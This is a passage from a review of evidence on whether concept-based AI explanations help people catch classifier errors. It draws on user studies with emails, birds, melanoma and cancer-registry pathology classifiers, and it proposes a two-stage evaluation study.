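In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues ran two studies in which people in the UK each sorted ten items into two classes. In one, 363 people decided whether emails were fraudulent or legitimate. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The researchers picked the items so that their concept bottleneck model was right on eight of the ten. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct.

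Some participants had no help and some saw only the model's label. Others saw the label with six concepts, coloured blue if the model had detected them and grey if it had not. A final group had the same screen but could also switch concepts on or off and see whether the label changed. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat".

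| Participants' accuracy (%) | No help | Label only | Label and concepts | Label and adjustable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Birds | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |
| Birds, when the model was right | 74 | 85 | 90 | 89 |

Neither version of the concepts significantly improved overall accuracy compared with the label alone. Participants also scored only slightly above the 80 per cent they would have reached by accepting every label from the model.

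Results were more encouraging for the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw only the label classified 55 per cent of these correctly, compared with 68 per cent for people who also saw the fixed concepts (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons). This is relevant to a registry, which also works with text and needs explanations that help people catch errors. But each participant saw only two such emails, so the gain amounts to about one extra error caught for every four people. A rough 95 per cent interval for the gain, calculated from the group sizes, is 3 to 23 percentage points, but it does not allow for repeated answers by the same person. Bogani and colleagues also report no significant gain on these emails for the group with adjustable concepts, although that group saw the same information as the group with fixed concepts.

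In the bird study, help of any kind raised accuracy when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the published averages imply that people without help classified roughly 69 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 50 to 60 per cent in the three groups with help. None of these differences was significant, but they suggest that people who don't know sparrows followed the model when it was wrong.

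Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when a task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use them. The bird study met these conditions, and concepts improved overall accuracy there compared with no help. Yet concepts protected people most from wrong labels in the email study, where the task was familiar and the concepts were vague. A registry that cares about errors should give the email result more weight than the overall averages.

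The comparison with unaided bird-watchers may also understate the model's benefit. The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Two-thirds of those who failed were in the group without help, so the people left in that group may have been unusually attentive.

### Correcting the concepts

Participants who could adjust the concepts saw 60 concept values each and changed an average of 6.9 in the email study and 9.6 in the bird study. They were more likely to change wrong values than right ones, changing 22 per cent of wrong values and 9 per cent of right ones in the email study, and 33 and 5 per cent in the bird study. But they left most of the wrong values unchanged, and more than a third of the participants never changed any value.

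Changing a concept made no difference to accuracy for emails. For birds, participants were right 88 per cent of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79 per cent when they changed none. The claim that adjustable concepts are better than a plain label depends on a comparison that leaves out the people who never changed anything. Leaving them out raised the group's average to 86 per cent, significantly above the 79 per cent for the label alone (p = 0.049).

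That comparison favours the concepts, because it removes the less engaged people from one group and keeps them in the other. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it fully explains the improvement, since the same exclusion made no difference for emails. However, extra effort may help more with unfamiliar birds. Bogani and colleagues also attribute the improvement mainly to better resistance to the model's errors, where accuracy rose from 60 to 65 per cent. But accuracy also rose from 89 to 91 per cent on the model's correct labels, which were four times as common as its errors. The correct labels therefore contributed 1.6 points to the overall gain and the errors 1.0.

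Wrong concepts can also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, among people who could not adjust the concepts, each additional concept error multiplied the odds of following a correct label by 0.72. For a person who would normally follow 90 per cent of such labels, one error lowers the figure to about 87 per cent and three errors to 77 per cent. The effect almost disappeared when people could adjust the concepts. A registrar who sees "COPD exacerbation" beside a correct label of "colon" might likewise reject the label and spend two minutes reading the report unnecessarily.

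The concepts did not change overall trust in the model in either study. People who had adjusted concepts were less likely than those given only a label to agree that the system could outperform a novice. This may have been a reasonable response to seeing it get concepts wrong.

### Dermatologists and melanoma

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested concept explanations with 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists or dermatology residents. Its model looks for features that dermatologists use, such as white lines or grey patterns, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. The diagnosis therefore depends on the named features, much as in a concept bottleneck model.

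Each clinician judged the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart. The images showed seven melanomas and seven harmless moles, with one image repeated. The clinicians first worked alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis, the names of the features and outlines showing where the features were. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies for melanomas and moles.

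| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and features | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.9 points (not significant) |
| Agreement with the model | 77.1% | 79.5% | 2.4 points (0.65 to 4.2) |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | 4.8 points (−1.2 to 10.9) |

The AI's diagnosis alone had already raised the clinicians' accuracy from 66.2 per cent, and the explanations added almost nothing. Chanda and colleagues report that the explanations did increase the clinicians' confidence by an average of 12.25 per cent (interval 9.06 to 15.74) and their trust by an average of 17.52 per cent (13.74 to 21.6).

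These percentages make the changes sound larger than they were. Judging by the published averages, confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 on a ten-point scale, and trust from about 6.7 to 7.0. The percentages are presumably averages of the percentage change for each image, so a move from 1 to 2 counts as a 100 per cent increase. The rise in trust was small but statistically significant. It was also hard to justify, because the model gave the same diagnoses with and without explanations.

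The agreement figures suggest that accuracy barely changed because the clinicians accepted slightly more of the model's correct diagnoses and probably more of its wrong ones, and the two effects largely cancelled out. If the model was wrong on about 19 per cent of the images, as its balanced accuracy of 81 per cent suggests, agreement with its correct diagnoses rose from roughly 80 to 82 per cent. The interval for wrong diagnoses includes zero, so the study does not establish that explanations increased overreliance, but it also gives no sign that they reduced it.

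A follow-up study by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that explanations helped. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, while their eye movements were tracked. Balanced accuracy was 79.9 per cent with the AI's diagnosis alone (interval 77.0 to 82.6) and 82.7 per cent with explanations (80.3 to 85.0). The gain of 2.8 points was significant (p = 0.013) and amounts to about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Among the 25 who took part on site, accuracy rose from 84.0 to 86.3 per cent, but the rise was not significant.

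The researchers suggest several reasons for the better result. The new classifier was more accurate, the dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence, and the screen showed only the most certain explanation instead of all of them. The study changed all of these things at once, so it doesn't show which of them improved the result. If the last reason is right, a registry would do better to show one well-supported concept than a list of ten.

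Another problem with both melanoma studies is that the explanations always came last, after the clinicians had judged the same images at least once, so any benefit from practice or a second look would count as a benefit of the explanations. The researchers cite evidence that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, but that evidence comes from radiology, and practice could help even people who don't recognise the images. Giving half of the dermatologists the explanations first would have dealt with this problem.

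Some of the gain could also have come from the dermatologists accepting a good model's diagnoses more often. They disagreed with the classifier in 109 of 753 cases when they saw only its diagnosis and in 95 when they also saw its reasons. The classifier's balanced accuracy on its test set was 86.5 per cent, higher than the dermatologists achieved in either round, so they could improve by deferring to it more often. The main results do not show how often they accepted its errors.

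The follow-up classifier was also changed to predict the diagnosis from one output and the features from another. Its explanations may therefore be unfaithful, since the features on the screen need not have determined the diagnosis. ShifaMind, the hospital coding model, displays its concepts in the same way. The dermatologists may still have benefited, because a correctly outlined white line is useful evidence whether or not the classifier relied on it.

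*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result from an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent when they worked alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction and 88.5 per cent when the scan also showed which areas had influenced the prediction. The improvement from showing those areas was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias.

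It is not clear which clinicians benefit most. In the first melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of skin imaging gained slightly more from explanations, but the follow-up found no relation between benefit and years of practice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that Gaube and colleagues found in 2023 that less experienced clinicians gained the most and experts did not gain significantly. A display that helps a registry's trainees may therefore not help its senior staff.

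### More acceptance of right and wrong labels

People can find an explanation convincing even when it doesn't help them judge whether the label is right. In the previous section's example, method A's explanations looked right for 86 correct labels and 9 wrong ones. Labels whose explanations looked right were thus correct 90.5 per cent of the time, barely more than the 90 per cent for all the classifier's labels. For method B the figure is 96 per cent, which would justify some extra trust. Concepts can easily look convincing beside a wrong label because many of them are true of the report whatever its label.

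The made-up registrar in the opening section accepted more correct labels and more wrong ones once she saw feature names. The table repeats her figures under "persuasive" and adds an explanation that makes her more suspicious only of wrong labels. In the two-choice test, as in the melanoma and bird studies, rejecting a correct label produces a wrong answer. When she rejects a label in the registry, however, she reads the full report and finds the right site.

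| 100 reports, 90 labelled correctly | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 80 | 88 | 80 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Correct answers in a two-choice test | 84 | 89 | 87 |
| Reports read in full | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Errors left in the registry | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The persuasive explanation ranks first in the two-choice test, although it leaves three times as many errors in the registry as the informative one. This is because the model is more accurate than the registrar, so she scores better by deferring to it, and would get 90 by accepting everything. A gain in overall accuracy, like the one in the second melanoma study, is therefore weak evidence that explanations help people check a model.

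The persuasive explanation saves 11 full readings per 100 reports, or about 22 minutes at two minutes each. A registry might accept three more errors in exchange, but it could save the same time without building explanations by telling staff to accept more labels.

Confidence scores can have this effect too. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested a breast cancer system with 28 healthcare professionals. High confidence scores increased trust but led to overreliance and lower diagnostic accuracy. Low scores reduced trust and agreement and slowed the participants down. A concept display could have a similar effect, because a registrar might read "lung cancer, 0.97" as the probability of lung cancer when the number only describes how active a feature is. In the first melanoma study, however, average trust was almost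 the same whether the model reported strong or weak evidence.

An experiment that includes only correct advice cannot detect overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has this limitation, which its researchers acknowledge. In such an experiment, the persuasive explanation in the table would look better than the informative one, because accepting more labels could only improve accuracy.

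Showing people false explanations can test whether they respond to an explanation's content or only to its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used this method on ten cases. The researchers shuffled the reasons for a recommended insulin dose so that each item had the wrong contribution beside it, and experts checked that none of the results was medically plausible. Clinicians then saw the dose with these faulty reasons, without being told they were wrong. Researchers could test concept features similarly by showing a registrar the features from a different report. If she accepted as many labels as she did with the correct features, she would not be using their content.

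In a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, also described in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to a model when it explained the features of the particular image than when it compared the image with typical examples. They were largely unaware that the type of explanation had influenced them, so asking clinicians about an explanation's effect would be less reliable than measuring their decisions.

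### Experiments with written cases

Experiments with medical text are smaller or involve a different kind of reader. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) recruited eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments. The physicians read ten short case reports, based on real outpatient letters, about epileptic seizures, fainting and seizures with a psychological cause. For each case, they gave a diagnosis, rated their confidence and wrote down their reasons, then assessed three kinds of machine-generated argument.

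Asking physicians for their reasons first is a good precaution that the brain tumour study by Wang and colleagues seems to have lacked. But eight physicians reading ten cases each give only 80 readings. If the model were wrong in one case out of ten, the physicians would have eight chances to catch an error, far too few to compare three types of explanation.

The task in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* is closer to registry work, because the participants annotated sentences from radiology reports. The explanations used the words and word pairs that contributed most to a simple classifier's prediction. But the participants were lay people, who may need help with terms that a registrar reads every day. The researchers also built the explanations for the experiment and caution that the effects may not carry over to more complex systems.

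Research on large language models has not filled the gap. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that research has mostly measured whether these models give correct diagnoses and has neglected how their explanations influence physicians. That study compares explanation formats, but it concerns radiology and tests explanations in ordinary language, not features inside the model.

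### From images to pathology reports

Concept explanations may add less to text than to images. A model may outline a white line at the edge of a mole that a dermatologist had not noticed, but in a pathology report, a pathologist has already named the findings.

However, a clinician can check a concept much more easily in text than in an image. She can find "CK20" in a few seconds and see whether the report lists it as positive or negative, whereas two dermatologists may disagree about whether an image contains a grey pattern. If people can check the reasons easily, they are more likely to notice when the reasons are bad.

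Concepts helped people resist wrong labels in the email study, which fits this argument, but the email concepts were not easier to check than the bird concepts. When two of the researchers labelled the items, they initially agreed on 74 per cent of the email concepts and 90 per cent of the bird concepts. Participants may have done better with emails because they already knew what a fraudulent one looks like. That would still be encouraging for registries, whose staff know pathology reports far better than most people know birds.

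A concept can also be correct when the label is wrong. In the invented report, "lung tissue" is correct, but the registrar needs to see "colonic origin", which contradicts the label. Participants in the email and bird studies could see contradictory evidence because the screen showed three concepts for each class, whether or not the model had detected them. An equivalent screen for 69 primary sites would need 207 concepts, and a shorter list might omit the one that contradicts the label.

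The experiments with concepts that reported results also used only two classes. Someone who doubts that an email is legitimate knows the alternative, but a registrar who doubts "lung" still has 68 other sites to consider. This matters less when the report contains the answer, as it usually does, because an explanation then only has to make her read it. The difference in error rates is more worrying. The models were wrong on a fifth of the items in the email and bird studies, whereas the best registry classifier tested by Metzner and colleagues was wrong on about 9 per cent of reports. A registrar who sees fewer errors may check less carefully, and the short experiments with volunteers do not measure what happens after thousands of reports.

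The concepts in these studies were also probably better than sparse autoencoder features would be. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images to train the first melanoma model, and the features came from established diagnostic criteria. If well-chosen concepts gave clinicians little or no benefit beyond the prediction, less reliable ones probably wouldn't help more.

In a 2025 experiment that Bogani and colleagues describe, Furby and colleagues gave people with expertise in dermatology a concept bottleneck model whose concepts they could change. This comes closer to testing what experts do with such concepts. But the experiment had no group that worked without help and none that saw only the label, so it cannot show what the concepts contributed.

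### Time on long records

The case for concepts is stronger when clinicians don't have time to read the whole text. Concepts can save little time on a pathology report that takes two minutes to read. But an oncologist with a patient's entire record, say 30,000 words in 60 documents, would need more than two hours to read it at the same speed. If a screen showed her ten concepts, each linked to a 100-word passage, she could read all the passages in about five minutes.

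The links would provide most of that benefit, and ordinary text search can also find passages. A concept feature could do better if it responded to meaning and not just wording, but a registry can't assume it does, since the living-room feature missed the French translations.

So far there is little evidence that explanations save clinicians time. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested the AICare system with doctors in kidney medicine and obstetrics. Among the 12 with complete screen recordings, it made no significant difference to overall efficiency. The effect on task duration was large among the junior clinicians, but there were only three of them. In the eye-tracking study of melanoma, dermatologists who agreed with the classifier made an average of 14.2 fixations per image without an explanation and 16.7 with one. At about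 0.3 seconds per fixation, they spent less than a second longer on each image when they had an explanation.

Saving time on a long record also carries a risk that is small with a short report. A registrar can read a whole short report in two minutes and notice a diagnosis that the classifier missed. An oncologist who opens only ten linked passages from a long record relies on the model to have found the important ones. If the colectomy for cancer is in document 43 and no concept points to it, she has no reason to open that document, and the passages she does read may all support the wrong answer.

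## Cancer registries that already use text classifiers

Some cancer registries in the United States and Canada run classifiers on incoming pathology reports. Published accounts of these systems don't describe showing concept features to registrars. The registries use rules to decide which reports a person must read. The largest system serves SEER (Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results), a programme of regional registries that covers about 48 per cent of the US population.

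### A classifier that can decline to answer

*Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, 2025) describes a convolutional network for SEER reports, trained and tested on 1.04 million labelled reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. The network predicts five facts about each report at once, including primary site (70 categories) and histology (599 categories). The National Cancer Institute, which funds SEER, requires 97 per cent accuracy before registries can use such a classifier.

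To reach that figure, the network can abstain on any of the five facts. Each fact has an extra "abstain" output with no training examples of its own, and the loss for a report is

L = (1 − q)(−ln r) + α(−ln(1 − q))

Here q is the probability of abstaining, and r is the probability the network assigns to the correct category, given that it doesn't abstain. The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second, weighted by α, penalises abstaining. If α is 1 and r is 0.8, any abstention raises the loss. If α is 1 and r is 0.1, raising q from 0 to 0.57 lowers the loss from 2.30 to 1.83. Over many reports, the network learns which kinds of text tend to produce a low r, so it can abstain on a new report whose correct category is unknown. Training adjusts α for each fact until the answers reach the target accuracy.

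| | Site | Histology | Subsite | Laterality | Behaviour | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention (%) | 91.8 | 78.6 | 68.7 | 91.7 | 98.0 | 52.2 |
| Accuracy when it answers (%) | 97.6 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 97.5 |
| Reports it abstains on (%) | 17.5 | 78.5 | 72.0 | 21.5 | 0.3 | 87.3 |

The classifier therefore labels all five facts on only about 13 per cent of reports.

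The table also lets us estimate how often the classifier's best guess would be wrong when it abstains. Out of 10,000 reports, the version without abstention would get 820 sites wrong. The abstaining version answers 8,246 and gets about 198 wrong. If the version without abstention makes as many errors on those 8,246 reports, its other 622 errors are among the 1,754 abstentions. The best guess would then be wrong for about 35 per cent of the abstentions, compared with 2.4 per cent of the answers, so an abstention is a strong warning to the registrar. For histology, the same calculation gives about 27 per cent, so the best guess would still be right for nearly three-quarters of the reports on which the classifier abstains.

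The 97 per cent is an average and does not hold for every type of cancer. The classifier abstained on 94.1 per cent of breast cancers coded as mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma. It gave the other 5.9 per cent a histology that conflicted with the registry's code, with no abstention to flag the error.

SEER registries use a related attention-based network that abstains in the same way. According to National Cancer Institute slides from 2024, it runs in 19 registries and codes 23 to 27 per cent of reports automatically, with over 98 per cent accuracy. *Path-BigBird* also puts the share coded automatically at about 25 per cent. Registrars fully review the reports that miss the confidence threshold and check a subset of those that meet it, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Autocoding Cancer* (2023).

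### Thirteen thousand explanations on one plot

To find out why the classifier abstained on so many histologies, Dhaubhadel and colleagues selected reports that it had correctly identified as lung or breast cancer. They kept the four most common histologies for each organ and took at most 1,000 reports for each combination of true and predicted histology, which gave about 13,000 reports per cancer. When the classifier had abstained, they used the histology it would otherwise have predicted.

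They then scored every word in these reports:

s = (e − ē) · g

Here e is the list of numbers representing the word, ē is the average of these lists over the whole dictionary, and g describes how the predicted category's score responds to small changes in e. A positive score for a word means that it supports the prediction. Like the audit trail in CAST, the method estimates an effect without removing anything. It takes one or two seconds per report, whereas LIME took minutes because it needed about 50,000 altered copies of each report to produce stable results. Kulsoom and colleagues used only 1,000 copies, although their texts were much shorter.

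Next, the researchers added up the scores for repeated words and dropped words with little influence overall. This produced a table with one row per report and one column per word. The rows below are invented examples.

| Lung report | "adenocarcinoma" | "squamous" | "small" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma only | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Squamous carcinoma only | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Squamous carcinoma, with "non-small cell" in an earlier note | 0 | 0.8 | −0.3 |

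Finally, they found the two directions along which the rows differed most and plotted each report as a point. Reports that mention a single histology form narrow rays from the centre, with one ray for each histology. The third invented report would lie just beside the squamous ray, because "small" counts slightly against the prediction.

Dhaubhadel and colleagues used these plots to identify four sources of error. The first is overlap between categories, because squamous carcinoma is a type of non-small cell carcinoma but the training treated the two as unrelated. The second is conflicting evidence, when a report names several histologies. The third is too little information in the report. The fourth, which the researchers call label noise, is when the text clearly supports one histology but the registry's code is for another. They read all 29 reports that the classifier had wrongly labelled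 as squamous carcinoma and found that the texts fitted this account.

A code treated as "label noise" may be correct. The registrar may have used other documents, and SEER's coding rules for ambiguous lung reports depend on what a physician has confirmed or how the patient was treated. In such cases, an explanation based on the report alone would appear to support the classifier over the registrar's correct code.

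Some breast reports contained no words specific to a histology, yet the classifier correctly returned "ductal carcinoma". Ductal carcinoma is so common among breast cancers that knowing the organ is enough to make it a good guess. A registrar who saw a feature called "ductal carcinoma" might assume that the report contained evidence for it.

### Metastases and reports about several organs

The histology study could not show whether the classifier confuses lung cancer with breast cancer, because it included only reports with the correct organ. *Why I'm not Answering*, an earlier study by Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020), examined errors in identifying the primary site. It used LIME to find words that counted for or against abstaining in 320 abstained reports for each of three cancers.

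| Abstained reports | Breast | Lung | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report names the organ | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| "metast" favours abstaining, when LIME highlights it | 71% | 31% | 36% |
| "node" favours abstaining, when LIME highlights it | 7% | 9% | 9% |

The 2020 study concludes that mentions of metastases, lymph nodes or several organs led the classifier to abstain. Its figures only partly support this. The stem "metast" usually favoured abstaining in breast reports but usually counted against it in the other two groups. The word "node" almost always counted against abstaining, perhaps because which nodes a surgeon removes reveals the type of cancer. The evidence about several organs is more direct. Among the lung reports where the classifier abstained and LIME highlighted the word "lung", the word favoured abstaining in about a third, and the researchers found that reports with this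 pattern discussed more than one part of the body.

The invented report would be a good candidate for abstention, because it discusses two organs and a metastasis.

### Developers and registrars

The histology findings are intended for developers. Dhaubhadel and colleagues suggest removing noisy reports from the training data, labelling conflicting reports more carefully, and reducing the penalty for confusing a category with its own subtype. They acknowledge that they have not shown that these changes improve the classifier. They also suggest that their word scores can be computed fast enough to display while a registrar works, but they did not test this. The journal version, *Global Explainability of A Deep Abstaining Classifier for Cancer Pathology Reports* (2026), calls the classifier "currently deployed". If registries use the attention-based network instead, its errors may have different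 causes.

Registrars apparently receive much less information. In the US health department's inventory of AI systems, the entry *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project* describes the output as generally a predicted category and a confidence score.

An explanation can be good enough for a developer and still mislead a registrar. If the word scores are roughly right for 900 of 1,000 reports, a developer can see that "non-small cell" often causes errors and change the training. A registrar checking one of the other 100 reports gets a wrong reason and has no pattern to compare it with. The topological map that Spannaus and colleagues made of a registry classifier has the same limitation, since it describes groups of reports. Developers can also test an explanation by retraining the model and measuring its accuracy, which a registrar cannot do.

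### Six votes and a language model

The British Columbia Cancer Registry treats disagreement between models as a warning that a classification may be wrong. *ELM* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the registry's system, which assigns each report to one of 19 tumour groups, such as breast or colorectal. The registry previously used a rule-based program that assigned no group to about 40 per cent of cancer reports and made so many errors on the rest that registrars checked them all.

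ELM first runs six classifiers built from three clinical language models. Three of the classifiers read the first 512 tokens of a report and the other three read the last 512. ELM accepts a tumour group if at least five of the six agree, unless the group is cervix, multiple myeloma, skin or unknown primary, which the registry considers difficult. For the other 15 to 20 per cent of reports, Mistral Nemo, a language model with 12 billion parameters, chooses from a short list of usually two to four groups and gives a reason.

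Registrars had labelled 2,058 test reports individually, which avoids the mismatch between a report and a code based on other documents.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Rule-based program (estimated from registry data) | 0.64 |
| One classifier, on average | 0.87 |
| Mistral Nemo alone, choosing from all 19 groups | 0.88 |
| Vote of six classifiers | 0.91 |
| ELM | 0.94 |

ELM misclassified 123 reports. Confusion about metastases caused 31 per cent of these errors, and reports of several primary cancers caused another 19 per cent. One report described a liver biopsy with "adenocarcinoma consistent with colorectal primary", but ELM classified it as gastrointestinal, a group separate from colorectal that includes stomach and pancreatic cancers. This is nearly the same problem as in the invented report.

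Registrars review the reports that go to Mistral Nemo, those in the difficult groups and a random 5 per cent of the total. The language model therefore gives them a better suggestion to start from, but they still have to do the review. Errors on which the classifiers agreed are the most likely to remain in the registry. Gondara and colleagues do not separate these from the other errors, so the F1 of 0.94 does not measure how accurate the registry's data are after review.

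Agreement among the six classifiers is also weaker evidence than six independent votes would be. Five matching votes must include at least two based on each end of the report, which helps with long documents. But when a report is shorter than 512 tokens, as the invented one is, all six classifiers read the same text. If all six had learned to rely on the specimen line, they would agree on "lung", and a registrar would see the report only if it was in the random sample.

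Mistral Nemo's reasons need similar caution because the prompt asks for the tumour group before the reason. If the model answers in that order, the written reason cannot have produced the choice, though it may still point the registrar to the right passage.

### What each check adds

| Check | What a registrar learns | What she still doesn't know | Results from working registries |
|---|---|---|---|
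| Abstention | The classifier often fails on reports like this | Which part of the report is difficult | Share of reports coded and accuracy |
| Disagreement between models | The label depends on which model reads the report, or which end | Whether the models share an error | Less manual review; audits found no increase in errors |
| Quoted source text | Where to find some of the evidence | Whether the classifier used it, and what other passages say | None reported |
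| Concept features | What the classifier may have detected | Whether the name is right and the feature affected the label | None reported |

Abstention and disagreement help a registry choose which reports to read. Quotations and concept features could then help the registrar who reads them. For the invented report, the quotation "consistent with colonic origin" would let the registrar decide in seconds. Software can also verify that a quoted passage appears in the report, but checking whether a feature's name is accurate takes an experiment.

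Concept features would probably be most useful on reports that the classifier declines to label, because registrars read these anyway and the classifier's suggested label is often wrong. In a 2023 Oak Ridge National Laboratory account, project co-leader Heidi Hanson says the computer's suggestion is still helpful below the threshold, but the published figures don't include how often registrars accept wrong suggestions. The declined reports also contain conflicting evidence, so showing only the features that support the suggested label could mislead registrars.

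Registries can also train a separate classifier to produce a warning they need. The National Cancer Institute's 2024 slides describe one that detects metastases. On 5,389 test reports, it found 87 per cent of those with metastases, and 81 per cent of its positive results were correct. *Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection in pathology reports* describes later work with 60,471 reports from four SEER registries. A registrar who saw "possible metastasis" from such a classifier would know how often the warning is wrong, which she would not know for an autoencoder feature with the same name.

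### Time saved and missing comparisons

The reported time savings are hard to verify. In 2023, Oak Ridge claimed that the SEER classifier saved 46,000 hours a year in 13 registries while coding 17.5 per cent of reports. A year later, the National Cancer Institute put the saving at about 14,000 hours, although 19 registries were using the classifier and it was coding a larger share of reports. The two estimates may cover different sets of reports. The Cancer History Project's *Celebrating 50 years of SEER* gives a saving of about 65 seconds per report. At that rate, 46,000 hours corresponds to 2.5 million reports, which could be every report the classifier reads, and 14,000 hours corresponds to about 775,000, which could be only the reports it codes by itself.

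ELM's reported time savings are also inconsistent. Gondara and colleagues say that it has cut manual review by 60 to 70 per cent and saves about 900 hours a year. But assigning tumour groups took 900 hours in total, so that cut would save only 540 to 630. They report that quarterly audits found no more errors than there were with fully manual work, but they give no error rates.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory says in *ORNL research helps cut cancer pathology reporting time* that its software played a critical role in cutting the delay between diagnosis and processing from 22 months to 14. Without a comparison to similar registries that did not use the software, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from other changes. Registries can make better comparisons, as Tagliabue, Maghini and colleagues (2006) did in *Consistency and accuracy of diagnostic cancer codes generated by automated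 registration* when they compared a Lombardy registry's automatic codes for 1997 with codes trained staff had assigned by hand for the same year.

Even a well-measured success in a registry would be weak evidence that a classifier helps in patient care. HHS lists the SEER project as affecting neither rights nor safety. A wrong registry code makes the statistics less accurate, whereas a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment. A registry also benefits if the classifier handles the easiest quarter of its reports and leaves the rest to staff. An oncologist is more likely to want help with a metastasis of uncertain origin or a tumour of mixed type, cases that the classifiers often decline or get wrong.

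## A study that would test faithfulness and usefulness together

Researchers have tested named features inside models and shown concepts to people, but they have seldom done both with the same features. If a trial found that concept features didn't help registrars catch errors, it would be unclear whether the names misdescribed the classifier or the registrars ignored accurate information. The two-stage study proposed below could separate these explanations. It combines published methods, but nobody appears to have run it, and its numerical limits are suggestions.

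Stage one tests the features by computer and discards those that fail. Stage two shows the surviving features to registrars and pathologists and counts the errors they catch. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for AI that reads tissue images. It uses "causal validity" for whether changing a highlighted feature changes the prediction, and "causability" for whether the explanation gives a pathologist a clinically meaningful understanding. It argues that clinical trust requires both. Stage two measures experts' decisions rather than their approval of an explanation, because approval mainly shows that the explanation is plausible.

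### Stage one: choosing the features

| Property | Test | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the label | Remove the feature from reports on which it is active | Changes the label's probability by at least 5 points on average, and by more than a random direction of the same size |
| Accuracy of the name | Two registrars who can't see the label read reports from another hospital | The name fits at least 90% of the reports on which the feature is active |
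| Stability | Train the autoencoder three times | The feature has a close match in all three runs (cosine similarity of 0.7 or more) |

These limits would exclude many features. Only about a fifth of the features that Sainsbury and colleagues examined at one layer would pass the stability test. The made-up "lung cancer" feature, which was active on 80 lung reports and 90 others, would fail the name test because only 47 per cent of the reports it was active on were lung reports. The name test should include difficult reports, such as those on lung tissue containing a tumour from elsewhere.

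Because features can replace each other, researchers should also remove those with similar names as a group. A feature for one hospital's report template would not activate at another hospital. This should count as a pass, because a registrar needs to see when an artefact feature drives the label.

Researchers should also include features that count against a label. In the invented report of a colon tumour in lung tissue, the useful feature would be something like "metastasis", which might lower the probability of "lung" without changing the predicted label.

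Researchers would have to publish the limits before seeing the results; otherwise, they could relax a limit to keep a feature they liked. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends registering studies in advance for the same reason. Researchers could stop the study before recruiting readers if fewer than half of the classifier's wrong predictions have an admitted feature to display.

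### Stage two: five displays

Each reader sees full reports with the classifier's label for each primary site, and either accepts the label or enters another. The table shows what the five groups might see for the invented report, which the classifier has wrongly labelled "lung".

| Display | Example |
|---|---|
| Prediction alone | Lung |
| Prediction with confidence | Lung, 0.98 |
| Highlighted source text | Lung, with "lung, right lower lobe" highlighted |
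| Concept features | Lung. For: "lung tissue". Against: "metastasis", "CK20 positive" |
| Placebo features | Lung. For: "lung tissue", "TTF-1 positive". Against: "previous breast cancer" |

The placebo features would be real features of a different report that the classifier also labelled "lung". A computer would pick that report at random and match the number of features. The highlighted text would be the passage whose removal most lowers the label's probability.

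Each reader should be randomly assigned one display and use it throughout the study. If the display changed from report to report, habits from one display would carry over to the next. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows that randomising individual decisions gives biased results when people come to rely on an algorithm more, tire of its alerts or learn when to trust it. Registrars and pathologists should be randomised separately, and no pathologist should judge a report they signed.

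Readers should not know what the other groups see. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) took this precaution when it randomly assigned clinicians to different types of AI advice. Starting with a few reports that show no prediction would measure each reader's own skill. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment that opened with three such cases.

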